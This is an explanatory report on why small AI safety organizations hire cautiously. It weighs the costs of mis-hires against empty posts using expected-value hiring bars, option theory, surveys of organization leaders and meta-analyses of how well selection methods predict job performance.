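# The cost of bad hires and caution in hiring at small AI safety organizations

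## What are the two hiring errors, and what do small AI safety organizations say about them?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some people in the field work at large AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many others work at small organizations, which include research nonprofits, university labs, policy groups, and "field-building" groups that recruit and train people for the rest of the field. In this report, "small" means fewer than about 50 staff, and often fewer than 10.

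Small AI safety organizations regularly appeal for more people, and a single post can draw hundreds of applications. Yet some posts stay open for months, and candidates describe employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. The usual reasons are that a bad hire takes up scarce supervisors' time, strains a small team, and may leak sensitive work or embarrass the organization. Critics answer that leaving a post empty also does harm, and that people who think they have only a few years to reduce the risks from AI should take that harm into account.

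### Two errors and four outcomes

A mis-hire, or false positive, is a person who gets the job and turns out to be unsuited to it or harmful to the team. A missed hire, or false negative, is a person the organization rejects who would have done the job well. When a research group of ten wants to hire an engineer to run its experiments, each decision about an applicant has one of four outcomes.

| | Suited to the role | Unsuited to the role |
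|---|---|---|
| Hired | Good hire: the engineer runs the experiments with little help. | Mis-hire: the engineer did well on a tidy work test but needs daily direction, and the group's one senior researcher loses much of each week to giving it. |
| Rejected | Missed hire: the group turns down an engineer from a bank because nobody there can judge her record. She would have run the experiments well, and the post stays open. | Correct rejection: the applicant could not have done the work, and the group loses only the time it spent on the application. |

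The mis-hired engineer in this example may be competent, and he might do well at a company that could spare a manager for him. "Unsuited" therefore describes a poor match between a person, a role and a particular group.

Employers also learn more from a mis-hire than from a missed hire. A group works beside its mis-hire every day, and its members remember the episode for years. When the engineer from the bank takes a job elsewhere, the group never finds out what she would have done. So hiring managers can draw on experience when they talk about mis-hires but mostly have to guess about missed hires.

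An organization misses a hire when it rejects someone who could have filled a post, then leaves the post empty or gives it to someone unsuited. In the latter case it makes both errors at once. Many suited people are rejected only because there are too few posts. One hiring manager in the field routinely finds at least 20 applicants per round who look ready to advance. If all 20 could do the job and there is one post, even an employer with perfect judgment will reject 19 suited people. The number of disappointed applicants is therefore a poor guide to the number of missed hires.

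A cautious employer sets a high hiring bar, which is the probability of success that the employer must see in a candidate before making an offer. An employer who raises the bar without learning more about the applicants will make fewer mis-hires and more missed hires.

### How much of the staff one hire is

For a 2024 study, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety and sorted the field's research employers into four kinds: the safety teams of large AI companies, independent technical organizations, academic labs and governance organizations. They split the independent technical organizations into small ones, with fewer than 10 full-time staff, and growing ones, with 10 to 30. Most of the small ones exist to pursue one researcher's ideas. They tend to be short of money, and their founders also act as managers. Organizations start to need dedicated managers as they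 approach 20 staff.

Field-building groups can be even smaller. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, had only three employees until the spring of 2026 (Zurek 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*). Rough estimates for the whole field in 2025 put about 620 full-time staff at 68 technical organizations, an average of nine each, and about 490 at 45 policy, governance and advocacy organizations, an average of eleven each. These totals include teams inside large companies and are partly guesses based on websites, so they give only an order of magnitude.

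A new hire makes up 25% of the staff at an organization that had three people, 9% at one that had ten, and 2% at one that had 50. These percentages can understate the risk to a very small organization, which may have one person doing all its operations or policy work and no colleague who could cover if that person fails.

Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why strong candidates struggle to find jobs in a field that career advisers describe as short of people. (80,000 Hours is a career advice organization that runs a job board.) In the discussion that followed, Ian Turner pointed out that Google had a little under 50,000 staff in 2013, and that an employer hiring on that scale can take more risk on each person. Google's good and bad hires average out within a year, whereas a ten-person group that hires once a year depends on how that one hire turns out.

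### What candidates and hiring managers report

The most direct evidence of caution comes from 25 interviews published in 2026. Eighteen were with professionals who had moved, or were trying to move, into AI safety from fields such as technology, law, government and healthcare. They averaged 15 years of work experience. The other seven were with organization leaders and people who recruit, match or train candidates for the field.

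Seven of the interviewees on the candidates' side described hiring as conservative. They reported long hiring cycles and organizations that explicitly preferred leaving a post unfilled to risking a wrong hire. They found this caution understandable but doubted that it still served the field, and they contrasted it with the risks the field's funders take in making grants. Some had noticed that organizations were reluctant to hire outsiders, especially people with long careers elsewhere. One had offered to volunteer and still met high barriers.

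In the most detailed case, a senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with the leadership, and a work trial (a paid period of real work before a permanent offer). The candidate would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior job in another industry.

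A process of that length may partly reflect the employer's fear of a mistake, but some hiring processes are long because they are poorly organized. Another candidate in the same set of interviews completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who had not seen the earlier work. An employer anxious to avoid a bad hire would have read that work.

The interviews are limited evidence on this point. The sample was only 25 people, and 18 of them were candidates. Most of the candidates came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about blocked routes into the field, which would attract people who had found the route blocked. The interviewers did not separate candidates who had since found work from those still looking. They were also trying to move into AI safety themselves, and in the earlier article they acknowledged a bias towards seeing a problem.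 Most importantly, the evidence that employers prefer to leave a post empty is second-hand, because it comes from candidates. Seven independent accounts are enough to establish that some employers have this preference, but not to show how common it is.

The interviews with people who hire help explain their caution. One organization received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Interviewees reported spending from 30 seconds on a CV to about five minutes on a candidate. One recruiter had calls with applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. Another organization found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background excelled. Managers who have seen this have reason to distrust a good application, but a quick reading of CVs would also miss people like the one who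 excelled.

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical work, for MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. He concluded that organizations "cannot afford hiring mistakes" while people able to supervise are so scarce, so they choose recruits who need little supervision. They put the most trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague who has. Teichman's wording is the clearest sign from the employers' side that bad hires are a serious problem for them. However, it is his synthesis of the interviews, which he presents as impressions without counting how many people said what.

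Other employers are less emphatic. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with hiring managers in research, policy and communications at organizations with fewer than 50 staff. They wanted people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently from the start. BlueDot recommends its own free course as the way to show that commitment, so it has a stake in how readers interpret the finding. Wanting people who can work independently from the start is consistent with fearing bad hires, but employers without that fear would want the same thing.

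Accounts by a single named organization are rarer. SaferAI, a group of about 14 people in 2025 whose work includes modeling the risks of AI, has published a hiring memo that one author wrote for its team. The memo lists "high talent density" among the group's top priorities, meaning a staff made up almost entirely of very strong people. It criticizes the group's practice of advertising a post, waiting, and picking the best applicant, because the best people for a post often don't apply. It recommends going through colleagues' networks, asking fellowship programs for shortlists, asking well-placed contacts about one specific skill at a time, and keeping a database of people the group might want to hire one day.

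This is a high standard, but SaferAI does not say in the memo that it would rather leave a post empty. The memo covers only how the group finds candidates, not how it assesses them, so it does not show what the group does with a finalist it is unsure about. The main worry in the memo is that there is an excellent person the group has never spoken to, which is closer to a missed hire than to a mis-hire.

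SaferAI's memo draws on *How to hire*, an earlier essay for startup founders by Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who takes a harder line. Altman tells founders never to compromise in the early days, and writes that it is "better to lose a deal or be late on a product" than to hire somebody mediocre. He thinks a single bad hire can kill a company if it is "left unfixed for long", but he also admits that some hires will always go wrong and tells founders to dismiss those people quickly. The memo adopts his advice on how to find people and how much time to spend on it, but does not repeat his advice never to compromise.

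### Empty posts and empty fellowship places

Small AI safety organizations leave some posts open for months after hundreds of people have applied. They also often hire through personal connections, which nearly all the accounts from an earlier round of conversations with eight organizations described as the usual way into operations and management jobs. Fear of a bad hire could explain both habits, but other explanations are possible.

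Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, offered two explanations for unfilled posts in his reply to Nick. The first is that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills or knowledge of the field that a role requires. The second is that organizations may lack the management capacity to absorb more people, because coordinating a larger staff is harder than outsiders think. If the first explanation is right, an empty post involves no missed hire, because the organization didn't turn away anyone suited to it. The second explains well why organizations never create some posts. It explains less well why an organization would advertise a post and then leave it open, since advertising implies that it expected to be able to manage a new hire, unless it was waiting for someone who would need no managing.

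A case in which an employer rejected a finalist it thought likely to succeed, with nobody else in line, would settle the matter. Candidates believe this happens, but they rarely learn why they were rejected, and the 2026 interviews contain no figures from employers on how often hiring rounds end this way.

The same behavior appears in fellowships, which are fixed-term training placements with a mentor that organizations often use to observe people they might hire. Zurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many also take fewer people than they have room for. Among the 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance, at least a few had left places unfilled despite plenty of applications.

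The acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of caution, since it falls whenever more people apply. Unfilled places are better evidence, because the limit on places cannot explain them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) observes that far more people apply than programs can accept, but a program can still have unfilled places. For example, a program with 30 places and 1,000 applicants will leave places empty if its staff think that only 25 applicants are good enough.

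Zurek's finding rests on her own research, which she had not yet published when she wrote, and she doesn't say how many programs or empty places there were. She had been in the field for four months and warned readers that she might lack context. She also doesn't define "room". A program might have money and desks for another fellow but no mentor who wants one. For the policy programs, she suggests that too few applicants meet the basic requirements, which would mean the empty places reflect a shortage of qualified applicants.

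If the finding holds, though, it complicates the usual explanation of why organizations are cautious. Fellowships end after some months by default, so an unsuitable fellow should do less harm than an unsuitable permanent employee, and the bar should be lower. Programs that still leave places empty may be protecting their mentors' time. They may also be overlooking suitable applicants, since some programs receive thousands of applications for each cohort and, as Zurek notes, can give each one very little attention. Reviewers could then sincerely conclude that there were too few suitable applicants.

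## When is an empty post better than a risky hire?

An employer with one finalist for a post can treat the decision as a bet. Let B be what the organization gains from a good hire and C what it loses from a mis-hire, with an empty post counting as zero. B is the value of the person's work, less their salary and the time colleagues spend managing them. C is the shortfall when somebody's work doesn't cover those costs, plus any damage they do. If the finalist has a probability p of working out, the expected value of an offer is pB − (1 − p)C. This is above zero when

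p > C / (B + C).

The fraction on the right is the hiring bar. In the table below, a good hire adds 100 units of value and the finalist has a 60% chance of working out.

| Loss from a mis-hire | Hiring bar | Expected value of hiring the 60% finalist |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gain from a good hire (C = 50) | 1/3 | +40 |
| Equal to the gain (C = 100) | 1/2 | +20 |
| Twice the gain (C = 200) | 2/3 | −20 |

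If a bad hire loses twice what a good hire gains, an employer who cares only about the average result should leave the post empty rather than hire a finalist with a 60% chance of doing well. Over 100 such hires, the employer could expect 60 gains of 100 units and 40 losses of 200, which would leave it 2,000 units worse off than if it had hired nobody.

The bar depends on the ratio of C to B, so an organization that does extremely valuable work has no reason to be more cautious than a less important one if its good and bad hires both matter more in the same proportion. In practice, employers also have to guess p, and they may guess poorly.

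### What risk aversion adds

The caution in that example comes from cost asymmetry alone. An organization that is also risk-averse, meaning it would accept a lower expected result in exchange for less variation, would set an even higher bar for hiring.

A small organization might fear that one disastrous hire could close it. Much of that risk can be included in C, the expected loss from a mis-hire. Suppose a good hire gains 100 and a mis-hire loses 200, with a 10% chance of also closing the organization and destroying future work worth 1,000. The expected loss from a mis-hire rises to 300, so the chance of success needed to justify hiring rises from 67% to 75%. Even a risk-neutral employer would make this adjustment.

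To see what true risk aversion adds, leave out the chance of closure and suppose that the organization's work is worth 300 units in total. A good hire would raise that to 400 and a mis-hire would cut it to 100. Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that the decision-maker cares about proportional changes, so that halving the total is as bad as doubling it is good. The employer then makes an offer only if

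p × ln(400/300) + (1 − p) × ln(100/300) > 0,

which puts the bar at 79% instead of 67%. If the organization's work were worth 3,000 units, the same attitude to risk would put the bar at 68%. Risk aversion therefore matters a good deal when one person can make or break a group, and hardly at all when the group is ten times larger.

It is less clear that a small safety organization should be risk-averse. Its founder may fear closure more than the harm to AI safety would justify, because she would lose years of work and her colleagues would lose their jobs. A hiring manager may be even more cautious, because her colleagues see the bad hires she makes but not the good candidates she turns down.

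### How the alternatives move the bar

The formula compares one finalist with an empty post, but an employer usually has other options. If ten finalists each have a 70% chance of success, the employer loses almost nothing by rejecting one, because the next is just as likely to succeed. But if a research group has two plausible candidates for research director and turns down both, it may go without a director for a year.

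Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* covered 25 people who attended a meeting of decision-makers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI risk among its main concerns. They estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first. The average was about $89,000 for a junior post and $455,000 for a senior one. For leaving the post unfilled, the averages were about $272,000 and $1.45 million. On these averages, an employer who hires the runner-up keeps about two thirds of the value of filling the post with its first choice.

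These are rough guesses. The respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, some found the questions too difficult, and a few high answers pull the averages up. The median value of hiring a second-choice junior candidate rather than leaving the post empty was only $95,000. Rethink Priorities thought this might be close to the cost of making a hire. If so, many organizations would do just as well to leave the post empty if they couldn't hire their first choice.

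Candidates who look nearly equal can also differ in how much they add. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives an invented example in which each hire takes up a tenth of a manager's time, and that tenth costs $100,000 a year. Three possible hires would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000, so after subtracting the manager's time they would add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The third is competent and produces two thirds as much as the first, but the organization would do just as well with an empty post. An employer whose managers' time is this expensive can have reason to leave posts open even if it doesn't fear a disastrous hire.

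Leaving a post empty also does harm, which lowers the bar for hiring. Suppose a good hire is worth 100 and a mis-hire −100, so the bar is 50% if an empty post is worth zero. If the empty post is instead worth −40, perhaps because a funded project slips, a good hire is worth 140 more than the vacancy. If the mis-hire would keep the project moving, so that −100 is still the full loss, C is only 60 and the bar falls to 30%. If the project would slip under the mis-hire too, C stays at 100 and the bar falls to 42%.

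An employer can also reject the finalist and run another round. Let B and C both be 100 again, so that hiring a 60% finalist is worth 20. If the employer expects a new round to produce an 80% finalist, hiring that person would be worth 60. Waiting is then better only if the loss from extra staff time and delay is less than 40. 80,000 Hours notes that search, selection and training can take over a year, and that an organization has to start over if the new person doesn't fit, so the loss can be large. An employer should therefore have some reason to expect a better finalist before rejecting a plausible one.

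### The case for taking a chance

An employer who discovers a bad hire can usually end the employment, while a good hire may stay for years. This can limit the loss from a bad hire, which this report has so far treated as fixed. The economist Lazear argued in *Hiring Risky Workers* (1998) that this makes uncertainty about a candidate valuable. A new employee resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a set price. The holder profits if the market price rises and can let the option expire if it falls. Similarly, an employer can keep a risky hire who does well and dismiss one who doesn't.

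Suppose a safe candidate would produce 2 units of value a year. A risky candidate is equally likely to produce 5 units a year or lose 3, for an average of 1. Someone who compared only the averages would choose the safe candidate.

Over ten years, the safe hire produces 20. The risky hire produces 50 if she succeeds. If she fails, the employer loses 3 in the first year, then replaces her with a safe hire who produces 18 over the remaining nine, for a total of 15. The average of 50 and 15 is 32.5, so the risky candidate is worth over 60% more than the safe one, even though she produces less on average in the first year.

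| Years the employer plans for | Safe hire | Risky hire, dismissed after one year if bad | Risky hire, dismissed after three years if bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 32.5 | 27.5 |

A risky hire who succeeds is worth 3 more than the safe hire for every year of the plan, and one who fails is worth 5 less for every year before dismissal. Since success and failure are equally likely, the risky hire matches the safe one when 3 times the length of the plan equals 5 times the delay in dismissal. The plan must therefore last about 1.7 years if dismissal takes one year, and five years if it takes three.

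The same reasoning changes the hiring bar when no safe candidate is available. Suppose that, compared with an empty post, a success gains 50 over ten years and a failure dismissed after a year loses 3. Hiring then beats leaving the post empty if the chance of success is above 3/53, or about 6%. Hardly any employer would hire on those odds, with good reason, because dismissal doesn't undo every kind of harm. If a failure also did lasting damage worth 20, say by driving out a valued colleague, the total loss would be 23 and the bar would rise to 32%. The option argument therefore weakens as more of the harm from a mis-hire outlasts dismissal.

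The case for a risky hire also depends on a large upside. That is plausible in research, where some researchers who study productivity have argued that people's output varies a hundredfold, according to 80,000 Hours. It is less plausible for a bookkeeper, who can't do the accounts many times better than a competent colleague but could make very expensive mistakes.

*Hiring Risky Workers* adds that the employer must have an advantage over rivals, such as private knowledge of which hires have turned out well or some obstacle to changing jobs. Part of the uncertainty must also be about how the person will perform at that particular organization. Otherwise competitors will bid up the pay of anyone who succeeds, and the first employer will have paid to try out the worker without profiting from it.

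Small safety organizations meet these conditions only in part. Much of their uncertainty is about whether a person suits a particular group, as with the engineer who needed more supervision than his group could spare. But a researcher who succeeds will often publish, and a richer AI company can then see how good she is. Unlike Lazear's firms, a nonprofit still benefits if she leaves to do useful safety work elsewhere, because that work advances its cause.

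The best evidence for the theory comes from major-league baseball, a labor market very different from AI safety. Bollinger and Hotchkiss (2003), in *The Upside Potential of Hiring Risky Workers*, studied the pay of players other than pitchers from 1987 to 1993. League rules tied new players to one team for up to six years, so a team that took a chance on a player could benefit if he became a star. The results supported Lazear's predictions that employers pay a premium for workers with uncertain output, that the premium is larger when the worker has a longer career ahead, and that employers pay it only when they have some hold over the worker. The study shows that teams were willing to pay for upside, but not that their gambles were wise, and few employers can judge their staff from statistics as detailed as baseball's.

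Other economists have reached the opposite conclusion about uncertainty. *Hiring Risk and Labour Market Equilibrium* (Orszag and Zoega, 1996) presents a model in which firms do best to hire more slowly when their applicants include many young people, because young people's future performance is harder to predict. So whether uncertainty favors hiring or waiting depends on what the employer can do after learning how well the new hire performs.

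### What a short horizon changes

The ten-year example suits an employer who expects to be doing the same work in ten years. Many people in AI safety doubt that they have that long, and a group that lives from grant to grant may find it hard to plan beyond two or three years. Over two years, the risky hire's advantage shrinks to 4.5 against 4, even if a bad hire is dismissed after one year. If dismissal takes two years or more, the safe hire is clearly better.

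Lazear's theory implies that firms which don't expect to survive for long will hire only safe workers. *Hiring Risky Workers* (Burgess, Lane and Stevens, 1998), which shares its title with Lazear's paper, looked for signs of this in staff turnover and found mixed results. Workplaces in growing industries replaced more of their staff, as the theory predicts, but older workplaces, which the researchers took to have longer horizons, replaced fewer.

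A short planning horizon is a reason to choose a safe candidate over a risky one when both are available, but a much weaker reason to leave a post empty. Suppose a group plans for two years and has only a risky candidate now, but could find a safe one in a year. If it waits, it gets one year of the safe hire's work, worth 2. Hiring the risky candidate now, and replacing her with the safe one if she fails, has an expected value of 4.5. Waiting is better only if a failed hire would lose more than 8 in her year, rather than 3. People who expect advanced AI soon should therefore worry more about both slow dismissals and vacancies, since a year-long vacancy takes up half of a two-year plan.

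The delay before dismissal matters as much as the length of the plan, and an employer may need less than a year to judge a hire. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, wrote that when it recruited research analysts in 2018, it needed about two months of an in-person trial in most cases to judge who would fit. With a delay of two months, the risky hire in the example would overtake the safe one in a little over three months.

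### The puzzle of the expensive recent hires

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of effective altruism organizations about the value of their staff. The leaders' answers seemed inconsistent with how they hired. In the 2018 survey, reported in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism*, the leaders thought of a typical recent hire and named the sum that would compensate them if that person could not work for anyone for three years. The 2017 survey, reported in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, used a similar question.

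| | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |
| Senior hire | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |

The 37 respondents in 2018 included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, though most worked on other things. The median respondent was indifferent between one good hire now and two of the same ability two years later, which implies that a hire loses about 29% of its value for each year of delay.

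Leaders who believed this still did not seem to hire as fast as they could. 80,000 Hours estimated that only 20 to 40 positions a year opened at about 20 such organizations, and people who looked well qualified complained that these organizations had turned them away.

80,000 Hours replied that a high value on recent hires doesn't make hiring the top priority, because a hiring round involves large costs, delays and risks. The leaders had valued people they had already found, trained and come to trust. A future hire might fail, and senior staff would have to spend time finding out. One respondent in 2017 explained that the organization didn't simply offer higher salaries because the bottleneck was "something like coming to trust and train people".

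In the hiring-bar formula, the survey figures correspond to B, the value of a hire who has worked out. Before a round begins, the employer can expect only pB − (1 − p)C, less the cost of the round, where p is the chance that the hire succeeds and C is the loss from a mis-hire. Suppose a good junior hire is worth the 2018 median of $450,000, a mis-hire costs $300,000, and the organization expects to find a finalist with a 50% chance of success. Hiring that finalist has an expected value of $75,000. If the round takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000, an illustrative figure that 80,000 Hours uses, the organization can expect to lose $25,000 by recruiting. So its leaders can truthfully say that a typical recent hire is worth $450,000 and still decide not to recruit.

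Once the round is over, however, the organization has spent the $100,000 whether or not it hires anyone. The finalist's 50% chance is above the bar of 40%, so the organization should make the offer. The cost of recruiting can explain why an organization advertises few posts, but not why it would run a whole round and then reject a finalist who is above the bar.

The remaining possibility is that a mis-hire costs far more than $300,000. People who defended slow hiring at the time argued that one disgruntled employee can temporarily undo the work of several good ones. If a mis-hire cancels out three good hires, C is three times B and the bar is 75%. They also mentioned risk aversion, but at these costs even a risk-neutral employer would set the bar that high.

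Commenters objected that the reply undermined the survey. Someone choosing between a job at one of these organizations and a well-paid career that would fund donations needs to know what a future hire is worth. Every reason that hiring uses so many resources is also a reason to lower that estimate. One commenter, who had recruited for a company outside the movement, described a hire who creates $1 million of value but uses up senior staff time that could have created $950,000. The hire adds only $50,000, so if the person could have donated more than that, taking the job was a mistake. He argued that if leaders already divide their time sensibly between hiring and other work, one more hire should be worth roughly nothing.

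In response, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff suggested that most leaders had probably allowed for the time they would spend managing the hire. That would leave only recruitment time to correct for, which he put at about a month of senior time, or 14% of a junior hire's value over three years. This is not very convincing, because 80,000 Hours had warned that the survey didn't get respondents to consider what else their employees' time could achieve, and that this inflated the figures.

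Other commenters thought the phrase "talent constrained" was the real problem. Readers took it to mean a shortage of able applicants, when the organizations lacked the capacity to take on the applicants they had. If neither money nor people could make these organizations grow faster, job seekers and donors might do more good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours largely accepted the criticism of the wording and proposed talking about shortages of specific skills instead.

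By 2019, 80,000 Hours thought mistakes were probably inflating the estimates, which most leaders had made after a couple of minutes' thought. It also suggested that some organizations could raise money so easily that extra donations meant little to them, so their leaders might name a very large sum without valuing the employee especially highly.

The 2024 survey avoided some of these problems by asking about a typical future hiring round. Leaders valued filling a junior post at $272,000 on average and a senior one at $1.45 million, roughly a quarter and a fifth of the 2018 averages, which were much higher than that year's medians. The 2018 question also covered a fixed three years and assumed the person couldn't work for any other employer, so the drop doesn't measure the difference in value between a proven hire and a prospective one. Still, these leaders placed a high value on filling a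 post even when they didn't know who the hire would be.

None of the surveys asked what a mis-hire would cost, so they can't show whether slow hiring was justified, but they do allow a rough check on how large that cost would have to be. An employer who leaves a junior post empty rather than hire someone with a two-in-three chance of success is acting as though a mis-hire would lose the organization more than twice what a good hire would gain it. If a good junior hire is worth $272,000, that loss would have to be more than $540,000, or over five years' pay at $100,000 a year. To cause a loss that large, an ordinary mis-hire whom the organization dismisses within a year would have to do harm worth several times their salary.

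## How well can a hiring process tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones?

An employer with a hiring bar of two in three still has to decide which candidates clear it. It has only scores to go on, whether marks on a work test or an interviewer's rough impression, and rejects everyone below some cut-off.

The number of mistakes a hiring process makes depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of applicants who would succeed if hired. It also depends on the predictive validity of the employer's methods, which is the correlation between people's scores and their later performance in the job. A validity of 0 means that choosing by score is no better than choosing at random, and a validity of 1 means that the scores rank everyone perfectly.

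### How a cut-off trades one error for the other

Imagine that 500 people apply for a post and 25 of them are suited to it, a base rate of 5%.

| | Suited people who pass | Unsuited people who pass | Share of those passing who are suited | Suited people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient cut-off | 20 | 48 | 29% | 5 |
| Strict cut-off | 10 | 4 | 71% | 15 |
| Strict cut-off, better test | 17 | 3 | 85% | 8 |

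With the lenient cut-off, the employer rejects only five suited people, but each of the 68 who pass has just a 29% chance of being suited. An employer that requires at least a 2/3 chance can't make an offer on that basis. Unless it can find out more about the candidates, it must use the strict cut-off, which rejects 15 of the 25 suited people. A better test, on which suited people outscore the others by a wider margin, would let the employer reject fewer suited people and pass fewer unsuited ones.

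An employer with one post to fill may not mind losing those 15, since ten suited people remain. The loss matters more when few people apply. If 50 people applied, with the same proportion suited, the average pool would contain two or three suited people, but in about one hiring round in four nobody would pass the strict cut-off.

A lower base rate also makes the same test less useful. If only five of the 500 applicants were suited, the strict cut-off would let through about two of them along with four unsuited people. The chance of a good hire would fall to one in three, and the employer would need an even stricter cut-off.

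Most employers reduce the trade-off by testing in stages, starting with a cheap test that has a lenient cut-off, then using a more expensive one for those who pass. But an accurate final stage can't correct the rejection of a suitable candidate at the first stage, which in AI safety is often a quick reading of a CV.

### What psychologists have found about selection methods

For more than two decades, the standard guide to how well hiring methods work was a 1998 review by the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, and concluded that most methods work considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

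| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (every candidate gets the same job-related questions) | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample (candidates do a piece of the job) | .54 | .33 |
| Test of general cognitive ability | .51 | .31 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 |
| Job tryout | .44 | no new estimate |
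| Reference check | .26 | no new estimate |

Much of the revision comes from a statistical adjustment for range restriction. Employers seldom hire the people who score worst, so a study of those they did hire covers a narrow range of scores, and the link between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers adjust the correlation upward to compensate. In the studies behind the 1998 figure for structured interviews, the raw correlation was .28. Adjusting for errors in supervisors' ratings of performance raised it to .37, and adjusting for range restriction raised it to .51.

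Sackett and colleagues objected to the second adjustment. Its size came from studies that tested applicants and later followed up those who were hired, but about 80% of the studies in this literature tested existing employees. Employers had usually chosen these people by some other method, so their scores on the new test should cover nearly the full range and need little adjustment. The 2022 figures omit the adjustment where it had no sound basis, and they also draw on newer data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) lowers the estimate for cognitive ability again, to .22, using data from this century.

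Critics answered that existing staff can be a narrow group too, since employers dismiss weak performers and promote strong ones, and that records from many of the older studies show a reduced spread of scores, known as range restriction. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett's group agreed that researchers should adjust for this when they have the information, but did not accept that a figure from studies of applicants also fits studies of staff. *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) called the new ranking "flawed and misleading" because differences between methods might reflect different amounts of range restriction.

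A small employer with hundreds of applicants has poor odds of picking a suitable one on either set of figures. The next table gives the chance that the highest scorer among 500 applicants is suited to the job. It assumes that scores and later performance both follow a bell curve, and that the suited applicants are those who would perform best.

| Validity of the process | 25 of the 500 are suited | 100 of the 500 are suited |
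|---|---|---|
| .19 (unstructured interview) | 14% | 39% |
| .42 (structured interview) | 34% | 68% |
| .61 (six methods combined) | 60% | 89% |

The figure of .61 comes from a follow-up for practitioners, in which Sackett and colleagues combined structured interviews with five kinds of test and questionnaire. Even with all six, an employer with a bar of 2/3 and a base rate of 5% should hire nobody, although 25 of its applicants could do the job. The old figure of .54 for work samples would give the top scorer only an even chance of being suited to the job. The strict cut-off in the first example assumed a remarkably good test, because finding ten suited people among the 14 highest scorers would require a validity above .8. With a validity of .42, the employer would find about three.

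So a post can stay empty after hundreds of applications, even if some applicants are good and the employer isn't unduly cautious, because the employer can't tell which ones are good. The calculation is probably too pessimistic when many applicants are clearly unsuitable, because a reviewer can reject those at a glance, and a larger share of the rest are suitable.

Validity also varies a lot around these averages. Sackett and colleagues suggest thinking of the validity of structured interviews as ".42, plus or minus .24", partly because some employers design their methods much more carefully than others. A group that bases its questions on a proper job analysis and trains its interviewers can hope to be near the top of that range, while one that improvises may do little better than it would with an ordinary chat.

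The hiring managers in the MATS interviews put the most trust in past work with a candidate or a colleague's recommendation, but there is much less evidence on these. The nearest equivalents in the research are job tryouts and reference checks, and Sackett and colleagues had too little information to revise the 1998 estimate for either. The estimate for reference checks was a modest .26. A trusted colleague's frank opinion may well be worth more than a letter from a referee the candidate chose, but the figures don't separate the two.

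### When managers overrule the test

Hiring managers often believe they can notice things about a candidate that a test score doesn't reflect. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, checked this belief at 15 firms that had introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The exact job is confidential, but it resembled data entry, grading standardized tests or working in a call center.

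Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behavior at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and could ignore it. Staff hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than staff hired without it. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, and several weeks of that time went to paid training.

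Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 445 managers who hired about 91,000 people with the test in place. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one was. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed 6 to 7% less time. If managers made exceptions mainly because they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better staff.

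A second comparison supported the same conclusion. It looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired at the same place in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. The greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate was imprecise. Managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers, but there was no sign of this in the data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of hires.

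The researchers acknowledge that they could see who was hired but not who received an offer, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants who got the job after the greens turned it down. The result held when they looked only at rounds with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely.

The study's implications for a research group are less clear, because its workers did one repetitive task on their own and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's private impressions to be more useful in skilled and complex work, and they cite evidence that expert reviewers of scientific proposals pick up useful information that is missing from CVs. The company that supplied the test had also tuned it by matching applicants' answers to their later performance, which a ten-person organization that hires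 once a year will never have enough data to do.

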